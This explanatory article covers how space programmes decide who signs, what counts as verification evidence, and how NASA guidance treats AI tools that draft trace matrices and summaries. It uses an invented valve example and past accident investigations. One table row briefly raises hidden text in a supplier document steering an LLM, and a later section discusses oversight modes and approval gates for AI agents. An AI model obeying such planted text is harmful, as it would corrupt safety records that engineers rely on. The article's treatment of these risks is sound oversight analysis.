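# AI in safety-critical space engineering: who signs, what counts as evidence and how reliance is controlled

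## Who signs and what counts as evidence in a space programme

AI in safety-critical space engineering means the use of AI tools by the engineers who specify, test and approve spacecraft and launch vehicles. Hardware, software or data is safety-critical if its failure or error could contribute to death, injury or loss of the vehicle. Engineers now use AI to summarise requirements, find links across documents, investigate odd behaviour in tests and in flight, and prepare papers for the meetings that clear a mission to fly. The organisations that adopted these tools already had long-settled practices for who signs a technical statement and what that person must have seen first. A sign-off is the recorded act by which a named person accepts responsibility for such a statement or decision.

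NASA's main rulebook for running spaceflight projects is NASA Procedural Requirements (NPR) 7120.5F, dated August 2021. In spring 2026 NASA listed it with a third set of changes and an expiry date of 3 August 2026. When NASA extended an interim version of the text to January 2026, it described revision G as pending approval. The software rulebook, NPR 7150.2, is at revision D and runs to March 2027. European projects mostly follow the standards of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), whose current verification standard dates from February 2018.

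These rules are easiest to follow through a single part, so the example below uses an invented valve with invented numbers. Job titles vary between projects, but the order of events is typical.

### From a mission need to a valve

A fuel line runs through the engine compartment of a spacecraft that has to bring its crew home from lunar orbit. If the line breaks, fuel escapes at 2 kilograms per second. Analysts calculate that the vapour may ignite once 1 kilogram has escaped, which takes half a second. The lead systems engineer therefore writes a requirement, SYS-12: the propulsion system shall stop the flow of fuel within 500 milliseconds of a pressure reading that indicates a leak. "Shall" marks the requirement as binding. The project manager approves it, and the engineering technical authority, an engineer who is paid and managed from outside the project, must also agree.

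No single part can meet SYS-12 alone, so the systems engineer divides the time between the parts involved. The pressure sensor gets 40 milliseconds, the flight software 140, the electronics that switch the valve 40, and the valve itself 250, for a total of 470 with 30 in reserve. Each share becomes a requirement at the next level down. Electrical power holds the valve open and a spring shuts it, so its requirement, VLV-08, is to shut fully within 250 milliseconds of losing power, at any temperature from −40 to +50 °C. The project's propulsion lead signs the valve specification for the buyer, and the supplier's chief engineer signs to accept it.

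More rules apply to the software's share. According to NASA's list of the NPR 7150.2 requirements, the project manager and the safety and mission assurance organisation decide together whether each software component is safety-critical. This component plainly is, so it must respond to an abnormal condition in time to prevent the hazardous event, and no single software event may set off a hazard. An operator must take at least two independent actions to override the software. The tests must also achieve 100 percent modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that every condition in every decision can change that decision's outcome by itself.

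Each of these requirements needs trace links. A trace link is a recorded connection between two items, such as a requirement and the test that verifies it. For the three most demanding classes of software, which include everything that flies with a crew, NASA wants each software requirement linked to its parent, the system hazards, the design, the tests and any recorded defects. It also wants the design linked to the code. The links have to work in both directions, so that an engineer can trace VLV-08 up to find out why the figure is 250, or trace SYS-12 down to find out what else has to change if 500 becomes 400.

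One of the links leads to a hazard report, which describes one way people could be hurt or the vehicle lost, its possible causes, the control against each cause, and the evidence that each control works. Here the hazard is fire in the engine compartment, a cause is a broken fuel line, and the valve is a control. The project manager and someone from safety and mission assurance both sign the report. In crewed programmes, a safety panel from outside the project reviews it several times as the design matures, and the report stays open until the evidence has been provided.

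### Four ways to show that a requirement is met

Verification evidence is the set of results that show a requirement is met. European practice recognises four methods:

- **Test**: operate the product in conditions like those of its use and measure what it does.
- **Analysis**: calculate or simulate, by techniques that the customer has accepted.
- **Inspection**: look at the physical item, or at source code, and compare it with the drawing or the coding rules.
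- **Review of design**: point to approved documents, such as a drawing, that show beyond doubt that the design has the required feature.

NASA usually uses four verification methods: test, analysis, inspection and demonstration. A demonstration shows that something works, without detailed measurement. ECSS counts demonstration as a kind of test. The difference matters mainly to people who must combine American and European verification documents.

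A verification matrix is the table that sets each requirement beside its method, its evidence and its state. Part of the one for the valve might look like this:

| Requirement | Linked to | Method | Evidence | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS-12: fuel stops within 500 ms | Hazard report | Test and analysis | Warm test of the whole chain; sum of worst cases for the cold | Open |
| SW-47: software orders closure within 140 ms | SYS-12, hazard report | Test | Timing run on the flight computer | Closed |
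| VLV-08: valve shuts within 250 ms, −40 to +50 °C | SYS-12, hazard report | Test | Cold test, slowest closure 262 ms | Open |
| VLV-09: spring keeps 90% of its force for five years | VLV-08 | Analysis | Fatigue calculation | Closed |
| VLV-10: valve shuts if power fails | Hazard report | Review of design | Approved drawing | Closed |
| VLV-11: arrow on the body shows flow direction | Assembly rules | Inspection | Inspector's record | Closed |

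The project cannot freely choose the verification method for every row of the matrix. Under NPR 7150.2, as NASA lists it, the project manager must verify *by test* any software requirement that traces to a hazardous event, its cause or its mitigation. SW-47 traces to the fire hazard, so even a good simulation on paper is not enough. The rule takes effect only if someone has recorded the link to the hazard. Without that link, SW-47 looks like any other timing requirement, and an engineer could close it by analysis without breaking any rule visible in the matrix.

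Before a test, the team must put the software under configuration management so that everyone knows which version ran. Any model or simulation needed to qualify flight software must be validated and accredited. Someone must evaluate the test results and record the evaluation. For hardware tests, a test conductor and a quality inspector sign the procedure as the team ran it, with every deviation written in, and the responsible engineer signs the report that states the conclusion.

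### The valve is twelve milliseconds late

The valve fails, as the matrix shows. The supplier cools one unit to −40 °C and shuts it twenty times, and the slowest closure takes 262 milliseconds. This is an anomaly, meaning system behaviour that departs from what was specified or expected, so the supplier opens an anomaly report (also called a problem report or, in Europe, a nonconformance report). The report records what happened, in which configuration and with which data, and later the cause, the corrective action and the signatures that close it. The investigators find that a seal stiffens in the cold, and a new seal would take nine months.

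The project manager may instead ask for a waiver, a documented permission not to meet a requirement that is already in force. The argument for it is that with 262 milliseconds in place of 250, the four shares add up to 482, which is still under 500. The reserve shrinks from 30 milliseconds to 18, but SYS-12 is still met and the hazard report remains valid.

The argument against the waiver is that the reserve runs out when the valve takes 280 milliseconds to close, and twenty closures of one unit are weak evidence that the flight unit, which has a different seal from a different batch, will stay below that figure. To judge the waiver, the signers need VLV-08, SYS-12, the hazard report and the raw test data together, because they would see a failure if they had only VLV-08 and a pass if they had only SYS-12.

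The propulsion lead requests the waiver, the project's change board discusses it and the project manager signs it. The engineering technical authority must also agree, as must the safety and mission assurance authority, because the valve appears in a hazard report. If the fuel could poison the crew, the health and medical authority must agree too. Where a waiver adds risk to human life, NASA also asks for the consent of the people who will bear that risk, through the astronauts' chain of command.

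NASA projects list each requirement of NPR 7150.2, the agency's software engineering rules, in a mapping matrix, and the technical authority who grants relief from a requirement signs there. Some relief doesn't need an independent signature. Safety-critical code must have a cyclomatic complexity (a count of the separate paths through it) of 15 or lower, but either the project manager or the technical authority may waive this limit if they give reasons. NASA's field centres can also grant some relief. *Project Management for Space Flight Systems* (2025), a rule of the Ames Research Center, covers only the parts of NPR 7120.5 that centres may decide on for themselves.

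### Two lines of authority

The project manager belongs to the programmatic line, which controls the budget and schedule and decides whether to proceed. Three technical authorities are outside that line: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) describes their role as a formal delegation originating with the NASA Administrator, with funding independent of the programmes they oversee. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* traces the arrangement to a recommendation by the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

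Headquarters delegates the authority to a field centre, which delegates it to a person who may work close to the project manager. That person's independence depends on who pays them and whom they report to, and doesn't always require a separate person for each job. NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, training material for an older revision of NPR 7120.5, allowed an engineering technical authority to also serve as the project's systems engineering manager, under written conditions, and described this as compatible with the principle that nobody grades their own work. However, someone who wrote SYS-12 and then judges a request to waive it comes fairly close to grading their own work.

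In May 2026, NASA announced a realignment that made its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, chief engineer as well. It said the change was meant to secure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions" (NASA, 2026). The mission directorates, which run the programmes, now report directly to the administrator. Astronaut and engineer Christina Koch becomes acting deputy chief engineer on 1 November 2026 (Dodson, 2026).

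The directorates no longer report to the chief engineer, so he no longer commands the programmes whose engineering he oversees, which is an improvement. But under revision F the associate administrator also decides whether the largest projects move to the next phase, and NASA's announcement did not say whether he keeps that power. His office is also responsible for NPR 7120.5 itself, according to the interim version (NASA, 2024). If he still makes the phase decisions, one person a level below the administrator holds both programme and engineering authority.

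### Disagreement and outside checks

An engineer on the valve team who thinks the waiver is wrong can use the formal dissent process. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), a set of slides from the Goddard Space Flight Center, defines a formal dissent as a disagreement with a decision or action that a person judges to be against NASA's best interests and important enough to need a timely review and decision by higher management. The dissent can be raised level by level, up to the administrator. NASA called this a "dissenting opinion" until 2020.

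The bar for a formal dissent is deliberately high. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, older training material, required a sound rationale, an issue important enough to justify a decision higher up, and a specific request that the dissent go on record. "The other alternative is better" did not qualify, so an engineer who would simply have bought a different valve has no formal dissent. Arguing that twenty closures of one unit cannot support an 18-millisecond reserve against a fire probably would qualify. The two sides then jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and take the paper to the next level of management. The written facts matter a lot at this point because the managers who decide were not in the test cell.

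Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is a second examination of the software by people who did not write it and do not answer to the project. Verification checks whether the product meets its requirements, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. NASA's IV&V analysts would check that the valve software shuts the valve after a leak, never shuts it during a burn the crew depends on, and can handle a failed sensor.

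NASA requires IV&V for its top category of projects, for second-category projects whose payloads fall in the two most demanding risk classes, and for any project that the head of a mission directorate selects. Only NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance can make the final decision to relax this requirement. The project must give the IV&V analysts the documents, code and data they need, answer every issue they raise and track each one to closure, but it does not have to agree with them. The analysts do not sign for the valve, though the record they create would be awkward for the signers to ignore.

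### The flight readiness review

The flight readiness review is the formal meeting to decide whether a mission is ready to fly. The project holds one first, then the programme, then the agency. At the agency's review for a crewed mission, senior managers from the programmes and the contractors state that their part is ready, the three technical authorities give their positions, and those responsible sign a certificate.

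The valve waiver is condensed as it moves up through the reviews, because no reviewer at the top could read every package. At the project's review it is a forty-page package with test curves. The programme's board sees one page on it, and at the agency review it is a line in a table of accepted waivers: valve closing time, 12 milliseconds over, system requirement still met. That line is correct, but it omits that the cold data come from one unit, and the people at the agency review cannot know this unless someone who read the forty pages brings it up.

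### The European arrangement

ECSS (2018) describes itself as a joint effort of the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry associations. Its standards define what a project has to accomplish and let those doing the work decide how to organise it. Europe therefore has no equivalent of the technical authority with its own budget line. Contracts serve much of the same purpose. ESA is the customer of a prime contractor, which is the customer of the firm that builds the propulsion system, which is in turn the customer of the valve maker. Under each contract, the supplier presents evidence at a series of reviews, from preliminary design to acceptance and flight readiness, and the customer accepts it or sends it back.

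For the valve, the supplier and customer would agree on the verification matrix at the start and keep it in a verification control document until every row is closed. Because the valve is already built, its maker asks for a waiver; if it had known before production that the valve could not meet the 250-millisecond limit, it would have asked for a deviation. A nonconformance board examines the late closure, and the customer sits on the board because the problem affects safety. Product assurance covers quality, reliability, safety, parts and software quality. In each company it has its own manager, who can report to senior management without going through the project manager. The standards also call for an independent third party to verify the most critical software.

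To count as evidence, a test or analysis must be part of the formal verification between customer and supplier. For this reason, BSI's *Space engineering verification*, the British edition of the same standard, leaves out the tests and analyses that engineers run during development. Even if the valve maker has shut its prototype ten thousand times in the cold, those runs do not close VLV-08, though they might well settle the argument about the 18 milliseconds.

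BSI also explains that the standard has no separate validation process and that a product counts as validated if it meets adequate requirements. Validation therefore depends entirely on whether the requirements are adequate. If the analysts got the 1 kilogram wrong, the compartment can still burn even when every row of the matrix is closed. NPR 7150.2 does contain a separate duty to validate software requirements, but this does not guarantee that anyone will catch a wrong number in a thermal analysis.

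### What AI is asked to do here

Most of these tools are built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text. An LLM answers a prompt piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation. The answer usually reads well, whether or not it is correct. A plain LLM also cannot draw on a project's private documents unless someone supplies them.

Retrieval-augmented generation deals with that last problem. The system fetches passages from a document store, such as the valve specification and the hazard report, and the LLM then answers from them. The engineer can trace the answer to those passages. If the search misses the page with the temperature range, the LLM answers without it. An AI agent goes further by planning steps and using tools such as search, databases or code. Asked about slow valves, an agent might search old anomaly reports, pull test data, write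 a short program to plot closing time against temperature, and use the plot to decide what to look at next.

Engineers want help with three tasks in particular, and each of them occurs in the story of the valve.

Summarising requirements reduces hundreds of pages to something a reviewer can read before a meeting, but a summary can confuse one requirement with another. If the summary states that "the valve closes within 500 milliseconds", it has applied the limit in SYS-12 to the valve instead of the limit in VLV-08. A valve that closes 12 milliseconds too late would then appear to be twice as fast as it needs to be.

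Tracing links means proposing which requirement belongs to which parent, test or hazard. A false link can lead an engineer to believe that a test covers something it does not. The harm from a missing link is harder to notice. For SW-47, the obligation to test depends on the link to the hazard report, so without that link the test could be missed.

Anomaly investigators search past cases and data for possible causes and rank them. For the slow valve, an LLM could suggest a stiff seal within a minute, because seals often stiffen in the cold and many old reports describe it. The investigators would still have to warm the valve, time it again and remove the seal before they could record the stiff seal as the cause and sign.

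## What accident investigations found about requirements, summaries and dissent

NASA lost two spacecraft at Mars within eleven weeks in 1999, and in February 2003 it lost the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven. None of these accidents involved AI, but in each one people made mistakes in a task that engineers now give to AI: tracing a requirement from one document to the next, investigating an anomaly, or summarising an analysis for managers.

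The boards that investigated the losses worked out how an error got past everyone who should have caught it. Their reports can't show how often such errors happen, because nobody convenes a board when an engineer notices a wrong unit and fixes it before it causes a loss. They also can't show whether an AI tool would have caught these errors or repeated them.

### A touchdown signal in mid-air

Mars Polar Lander was due to land near the Martian south pole on 3 December 1999. Twelve thrusters would slow its descent, and they had to stop the moment a magnetic sensor in any of its three legs detected touchdown. The lander was never heard from again. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, concluded that the thrusters had most likely stopped too early. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board found the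 evidence for this compelling but had no flight data to confirm the conclusion. It could not rule out six other explanations, such as a heat shield damaged by a micrometeoroid.

The sensors could signal a touchdown that had not happened. At system level, the project wanted the software protected against this, but the software requirements did not include that protection.

Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) lists missing computer code among the causes of the lander's loss. Without that code, a false signal could shut down the thrusters while the lander was still in the air. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* says the lander fell about 130 feet and hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour.

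A trace link between the two documents might not have prevented this. A tool that matches requirements by their wording could assign high confidence to a link between a system requirement about the touchdown sensors and a software requirement about the same sensors, even if the software requirement leaves out the protection. To notice the gap, a reader would have to compare what each requirement specifies and know why the software should not always rely on the sensors.

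Testing also missed the fault. Engineers derive software tests from software requirements, so a protection missing from the requirements can easily be missing from the tests too. Route Fifty names inadequate software testing as another cause. According to the Los Angeles Times, an outside panel estimated that the failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30 percent. That shortfall may help explain the inadequate testing.

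The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board, a group of experienced outsiders, also reviewed the lander shortly before it arrived. Its *Phase I Report* (1999), dated 23 days before the landing, contains eight observations specific to the lander, from fuel that might freeze in its pipes to confusion over who was in charge. None concerns the touchdown sensors in its legs. The board recommended a verification matrix covering every requirement. It also recommended a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. A fault tree that started from "thrusters stop too early" might well have led to those sensors, but the project would have had only about three weeks to draw it.

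### Pounds for newtons

That board existed because Mars Climate Orbiter, the lander's sister craft, had disappeared on 23 September. The orbiter used flywheels to control its orientation. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar array tended to turn the spacecraft, so the wheels sped up to compensate, and small thrusters had to fire periodically so that the wheels could slow down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, and the navigators at JPL needed to know by how much.

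A program on the ground calculated the push from each thruster firing and wrote it to a file. The software interface specification, which defined the file's contents, required newton-seconds, the metric unit, but the program wrote pound-seconds. Because a pound of force is 4.45 newtons, the navigation software took every push to be less than a quarter of its true size. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, so the small errors added up over nine months.

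The specification was correct and available, but according to NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), neither the programmers nor the testers used it properly. The Mishap Investigation Board saw no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. The spacecraft's computer did the calculation in the right units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of these data until long after launch. An early comparison with the tracking data might have exposed the error.

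The navigators noticed that something was wrong. Format errors made the files unusable for the first four months, so they estimated the pushes from the contractor's e-mails about when the thrusters were firing. Within a week of the files becoming usable in April 1999, the navigators could see that the files understated the pushes. The cause was harder to find, because navigators track a spacecraft partly by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from Earth, and most of each push went sideways. Still, estimates based on Doppler data alone kept putting the path closer to Mars than the other estimates did, and nobody resolved the difference.

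The expected height of the first pass over Mars then fell as the spacecraft approached:

| Time of estimate | Lowest point of first pass |
|---|---|
| Plan for the last course correction, 8 September | 226 km |
| Week before arrival | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before arrival | 110 km |
| Reconstruction after the loss | 57 km |

The team believed the orbiter could survive at altitudes as low as 80 kilometres. Shortly before arrival, people discussed a further correction that could have raised its path. But the operations team had not completed the analysis, tests or procedures for the correction and had no agreed criteria for deciding whether to use it.

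JPL had a formal process for reporting such concerns, the Incident, Surprise, Anomaly report. The navigators relied on e-mail instead, which, unlike an anomaly report, can go unanswered. Some members of the team did not understand the formal report's purpose. The operations project was flying three missions at once and had no mission assurance manager to follow up open reports. Before arrival, one navigator and the team lead handled the orbiter's navigation. The navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies on 27 September, four days after the loss, and the factor of 4.45 was found two days later.

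Edward Weiler, then head of space science at NASA, said in JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* that "the problem here was not the error" but the failure of NASA's systems engineering to detect it. That seems right, but an AI agent's ability to help would have depended on the records it was given. An agent that searched only the formal anomaly reports in the summer of 1999 would have missed the warnings in the navigators' e-mail. It might have done better by comparing the interface specification with the file, if someone had thought to give it both.

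### The last line on the slide

The space shuttle's anomaly records had a similar gap. Foam had been breaking off the shuttle's external fuel tank and striking the orbiter for 22 years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that the problem database included only strikes that managers had declared in-flight anomalies, which hid the full trend. Many managers saw the strike on the left wing during Columbia's last launch as another repair to make after landing.

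Engineers on the Debris Assessment Team had to estimate the damage from the foam strike while Columbia was in orbit. Boeing engineers working for the team used Crater, a model that predicts how deeply debris will cut into the heat-resistant tiles. A Boeing group in California had previously run Crater, but the work had just moved to Houston. This was the first mission on which the Houston engineers did the analysis without the California group's guidance, and nobody asked that group for help. Crater was useful within the range of its test data, but the foam was far outside that range.

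The engineers' slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", meaning that the model had predicted deeper damage in tests than occurred. Eleven short statements follow, spread over six levels of headings and bullets. Near the bottom, the engineers acknowledged that the flight was "significantly outside" the test database. The last line gives the volumes of the foam ramp (1,920 cubic inches) and the test piece (3 cubic inches).

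That is a ratio of 640 to 1. Later analysis reduced it to about 400, still far beyond what the tests could support. Edward Tufte, a data presentation specialist whose analysis the board printed, suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a more suitable title for the slide. He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly" on it, with meanings that ranged from barely detectable to fatal.

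Almost every statement on the slide was consistent with the test report, and the engineers had included the essential information about the size of the foam. A senior manager could still come away reassured, because the title was reassuring and the decisive figure, which contradicted it, was at the bottom of the page. Reviewers who only check a summary sentence by sentence against its source can miss this kind of problem, whether a person or an AI wrote the summary.

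The team's briefing to the engineers who supported the mission was cut to 40 minutes to fit the schedule. The Mission Management Team, which made the decisions about the flight, then spent three minutes on it. The slide was also about tiles, while the hole that destroyed Columbia was in the carbon panels of the wing's leading edge.

The managers were also at fault, not just the slide. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found overwhelming evidence that programme leaders had decided they were dealing with a maintenance problem long before any analysis began. Managers refused the engineers' request for images of the wing, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that could have shown it. Engineers at two NASA centres wrote worried e-mails that never reached the Mission Management Team, and the safety staff in the meetings were largely silent. A better slide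 would have given the managers a better chance to change their minds, but they had shown little interest in doing so.

### Why the board wanted an independent authority

The board found that NASA's organisational structure was much of the reason nobody with power had objected. The shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, costs, safety, technical requirements and waivers. It also bought its safety support from the field centres, so it funded the safety experts who monitored it. At the Johnson Space Center, one division chief held four roles across the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

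Under this arrangement, the programme had accumulated waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

In response, the board first recommended an independent technical engineering authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the technical standards, own the hazard reports, verify launch readiness independently and decide what counted as an anomaly. Only this authority could grant waivers from the technical standards. NASA's present technical authorities have separate funding but share waiver decisions with the project manager, as in the valve example.

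The board took as models the US Navy's submarine and reactor programmes and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks launches for the Air Force. At Naval Reactors, the office that runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, managers who hear no minority opinion have to do the critical examination themselves. The board credited the Aerospace Corporation's checks with a launch failure rate of 2.9 percent, against 14.6 percent for commercial launches. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figures come from a briefing at a forum of the same corporation, and military and commercial launches can differ in many ways besides who checks them. The history is stronger evidence for an independent authority. NASA's safety organisation was still not independent enough in 2003, although a presidential commission in 1986, government auditors in 1990 and a NASA-chartered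 team in 1999 had each found the same problem.

### Starliner and the people who can disagree

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after the Apollo 1 fire to advise NASA from outside. The panel's 2025 annual report, published in February 2026, dealt at length with Boeing's Starliner capsule, which took two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024 on its first crewed test. Starliner lost five thrusters on the flight and, close to the station, temporarily lost control in at least one axis. NASA declared neither a mishap nor a high-visibility close call. According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, the panel found that the lack of a declaration left NASA and Boeing staff confused about who could make decisions and who owned the risk. The panel asked NASA to rewrite its rules so that any event affecting the safety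 of the crew or spacecraft leads to a timely declaration.

The Columbia board wanted an independent body, rather than the programme, to decide what is an anomaly. Declaring a mishap is a similar decision, and for Starliner it came about twenty months late. NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, in February 2026, long after the astronauts had come home in a SpaceX capsule. Administrator Jared Isaacman called the failures in NASA's decision-making and leadership the "most troubling", as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* reports. In June 2026 the next flight, which will be uncrewed, still had no firm date and could have been as much as a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

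NASA's investigators traced part of Starliner's trouble to gaps in the agency's own knowledge. Under a hands-off contract, NASA lacked the systems knowledge it needed to certify the spacecraft with confidence, as Isaacman explained in Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. He added that NASA's wish to keep two companies able to fly crews had influenced its judgement of the risks. Separate reporting lines are meant to protect a technical authority from that influence. They do little about missing knowledge, because an engineer who doesn't understand a propulsion system can't give good reasons for refusing to sign for it, even if their salary is independent of the programme.

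According to NASA, the panel listed technical authority, the workforce, contracts, budgets and the growing complexity of crewed flight as connected problems. NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA's Plan to Land on the Moon* reports that NASA lost about 4,000 permanent staff in 2025, and that an audit by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, found effects on 70 percent of the agency's major projects. Space Explored's *NASA can build what's next, but replacing decades of experience is harder* (2026) reports that the agency lost about 22 percent of its civil service staff, that this affected 25 of its 36 largest projects, and that some project teams have fewer experienced people to review technical decisions.

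According to the Columbia board, reviewers without their own analysts either approve the engineering without checking it or try to win an argument in a meeting where the other side has more information. The remedy in 2003 was to give reviewers their own money and chain of command. Reviewers also need enough engineers to redo a doubtful calculation before the meeting, and the panel expects that by the end of 2026 NASA will have its smallest workforce since 1960. This does not show that a particular bad decision has already resulted.

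## What the written rules say about AI in engineering work

An agency that is losing reviewers has a reason to hand some of the reading to AI. But NASA and other bodies wrote most of their AI rules for AI that forms part of a spacecraft or its ground system, such as a program that picks a landing site from camera images. The vehicle acts on that program's errors within seconds. An LLM that drafts a trace matrix (the table of trace links) for the valve software carries a different risk, since an error in the matrix does harm only when somebody signs it or skips a test because of it.

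Some rules cover only the first kind of AI, some cover only the second, and others cover both without distinguishing between them. The rules also differ in whether projects must follow them and in who can grant exemptions.

### Topic 8.25 of NASA's software handbook

*Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* is Topic 8.25 of NASA's online software engineering handbook. As of May 2026, it recommended that, "until Agency policy evolves", projects use AI only in applications that are not safety-critical, unless they have a documented AI safety case and risk controls that "the appropriate authority" has approved. A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

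Topic 8.25 is advice in a handbook that explains the requirements of NPR 7150.2, so a project can ignore it without breaking a rule. But NASA also says in the topic that AI must meet all the requirements of NPR 7150.2, which are binding. A project could decline to write an AI safety case and would still have to run the test that SW-47 needs.

NASA does not name the appropriate authority. For a component that appears in a hazard report, the obvious candidates are the technical authorities for engineering and for safety and mission assurance, who already have to agree to a waiver for such a component. But a project manager could read the phrase as referring to their own role, which would make the exception much easier to get.

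The topic applies to LLMs, retrieval-augmented generation and AI agents. NASA mentions both AI embedded in its software and AI in "decision workflows", and mostly gives the same advice for the two. This leaves it unclear whether using an LLM on the valve's paperwork counts as a safety-critical application. On a narrow reading, a trace matrix doesn't count because it never runs on the vehicle. On a wider reading, the term also covers data, so the matrix counts because an error in it could lead the team to skip the test of SW-47. The wider reading fits the purpose of the advice better, but it would also mean that an engineer's search assistant may need a safety case.

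NASA lists three modes of human oversight. In their usual meanings, a person *in the loop* approves each action before it takes effect, a person *on the loop* watches and can step in, and a system with people *out of the loop* acts alone within set limits. The project should choose a mode that suits the risk, write down what the AI may do, and decide who takes over when something falls outside those limits. AI agents also need approval gates, where they must stop until a person agrees. For example, an agent might search old anomaly reports freely but need approval to change one.

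NASA wants projects to measure whether oversight of the AI works, and suggests tracking how long reviewers spend and how often they override the AI. These numbers are hard to interpret because a reviewer who rejects only 1 percent of the proposed links may be using an excellent tool or may have stopped reading the links.

An AI system should also report its confidence, which should match its accuracy. For example, about nine in ten of the links it marks as 90 percent certain should be correct. When confidence is low, the system should offer several candidates, pass the question to a person or give no answer.

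NASA lists six documents as the minimum for a project that uses AI. The right-hand column below applies that list to a hypothetical LLM tool that drafts trace matrices.

| Document | What it might contain for the trace tool |
|---|---|
| AI suitability assessment | Why the job needs an LLM and not a simple script; how many wrong links the project can tolerate |
| Evaluation plan and benchmarks | Links that engineers have already checked, a pass mark, and a plan for monitoring the tool in use |
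| Data provenance and quality reports | Which versions of the requirements and hazard reports the tool searches, and how soon it gets new ones |
| AI safety case | What happens if the tool misses a link to a hazard, who would catch it, and what risk remains |
| Security threat model and red-team findings | Whether hidden text in a supplier's document could steer the LLM; results of deliberate attacks |
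| Architecture contracts and substitution plan | How the parts connect, and how to replace the LLM if its vendor withdraws it |

The evaluation plan is probably the most useful part of the required paperwork, and the evaluation needs to be repeated. NASA's article *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems* (2026) justifies continuous testing on the grounds that AI systems keep learning after deployment. Most LLM tools don't learn from each use, but their vendors replace the models and the project's documents change every week, so a test result from March may not hold in June.

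### "You can use AI as safety critical code"

Later in Topic 8.25, NASA tells software managers that "no provable means yet exists to certify AI/ML for safety-critical roles" (ML is machine learning), and that they must maintain human oversight and independent verification. NASA also writes, "You can use AI as safety critical code", but the project then has to develop and vet a plan for developing, training and testing the AI. It must also be able to explain why it is using AI there and whether the AI will generate actions "with or without any other checks".

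These statements conflict less than they seem to. To certify AI for a role, NASA would need a general method for showing that such a component is safe enough. Even without one, it can let people vet a plan, because they only have to judge one component in one use, with whatever protection surrounds it. For example, if an AI program proposes landing sites and ordinary, fully tested software rejects any site that is too steep, the signers can rely mainly on the ordinary software.

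The mention of AI that acts without other checks is harder to reconcile with NASA's advice, in the same topic, that managers maintain oversight and independent verification. It implies that a project could let AI act unchecked if it had a good explanation. The opening advice also calls for an authority to approve the safety case, whereas the later passage has the project vet its own plan and doesn't mention outside approval. A cautious project would follow the stricter advice in both cases. The handbook is only advice, so it can't loosen a binding requirement.

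One such requirement, 100 percent modified condition/decision coverage for safety-critical code, is hard to apply to a neural network, which has few of the explicit decisions that this measure counts. NASA acknowledges in the topic that traditional code coverage does not apply, and suggests that projects instead show that each component of the network affects the output. That is a reasonable substitute, but a project that uses it should get the technical authority's signature, because a suggestion in a handbook doesn't relax a rule in NPR 7150.2.

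In June 2026, NASA's list of handbook topics still included Topic 8.25 under the same title, along with a companion, Topic 7.25, on AI and software engineering. NASA is also planning revision E of NPR 7150.2, which would be the natural place for a binding rule.

### Advice on AI-drafted documents

NASA addresses AI as a document tool more directly in an article promoting the handbook as a source for generative AI. NASA suggests that engineers ask AI to propose which requirements apply to a project, outline an IV&V plan, or generate checklists for the reviews leading up to flight readiness.

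The article also lists guardrails. Qualified engineers and assurance staff must review and approve whatever the AI drafts. The draft should cite the handbook pages and rules it relies on. The project should keep the draft under configuration control and record the version, the reviewers and their reasons. If AI affects how a project derives requirements, verifies them or analyses test data, the project should plan for traceability, reproducibility and an independent assessment. These guardrails are sensible, but an article can't bind a project, even where it uses the word "must".

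With those records, according to the article, AI-derived material can serve as "objective evidence" in reviews and audits. In the handbook, objective evidence is a documented fact, such as meeting minutes or a signature, showing that assurance staff performed or confirmed an activity. Verification evidence, by contrast, shows that the product meets a requirement. An AI-drafted checklist with three reviewers' names on it can be good objective evidence that a review took place, but it doesn't show that the valve shuts in 250 milliseconds.

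In August and September 2025, NASA added AI-drafted text to some of the handbook's own pages, including the one on tool accreditation. It keeps a log of these pages.

### Accrediting a tool

Tool accreditation, or qualification, is a formal judgement that people may rely on a software tool for a stated engineering purpose. NPR 7150.2 has required this since long before LLMs. Under requirement SWE-136, the project manager must validate and accredit the software tools needed to develop or maintain software. NASA's *Appendix A. Definitions* defines accreditation as official acceptance of a tool for a specific purpose, so accrediting an LLM to summarise requirements does not accredit it to trace them.

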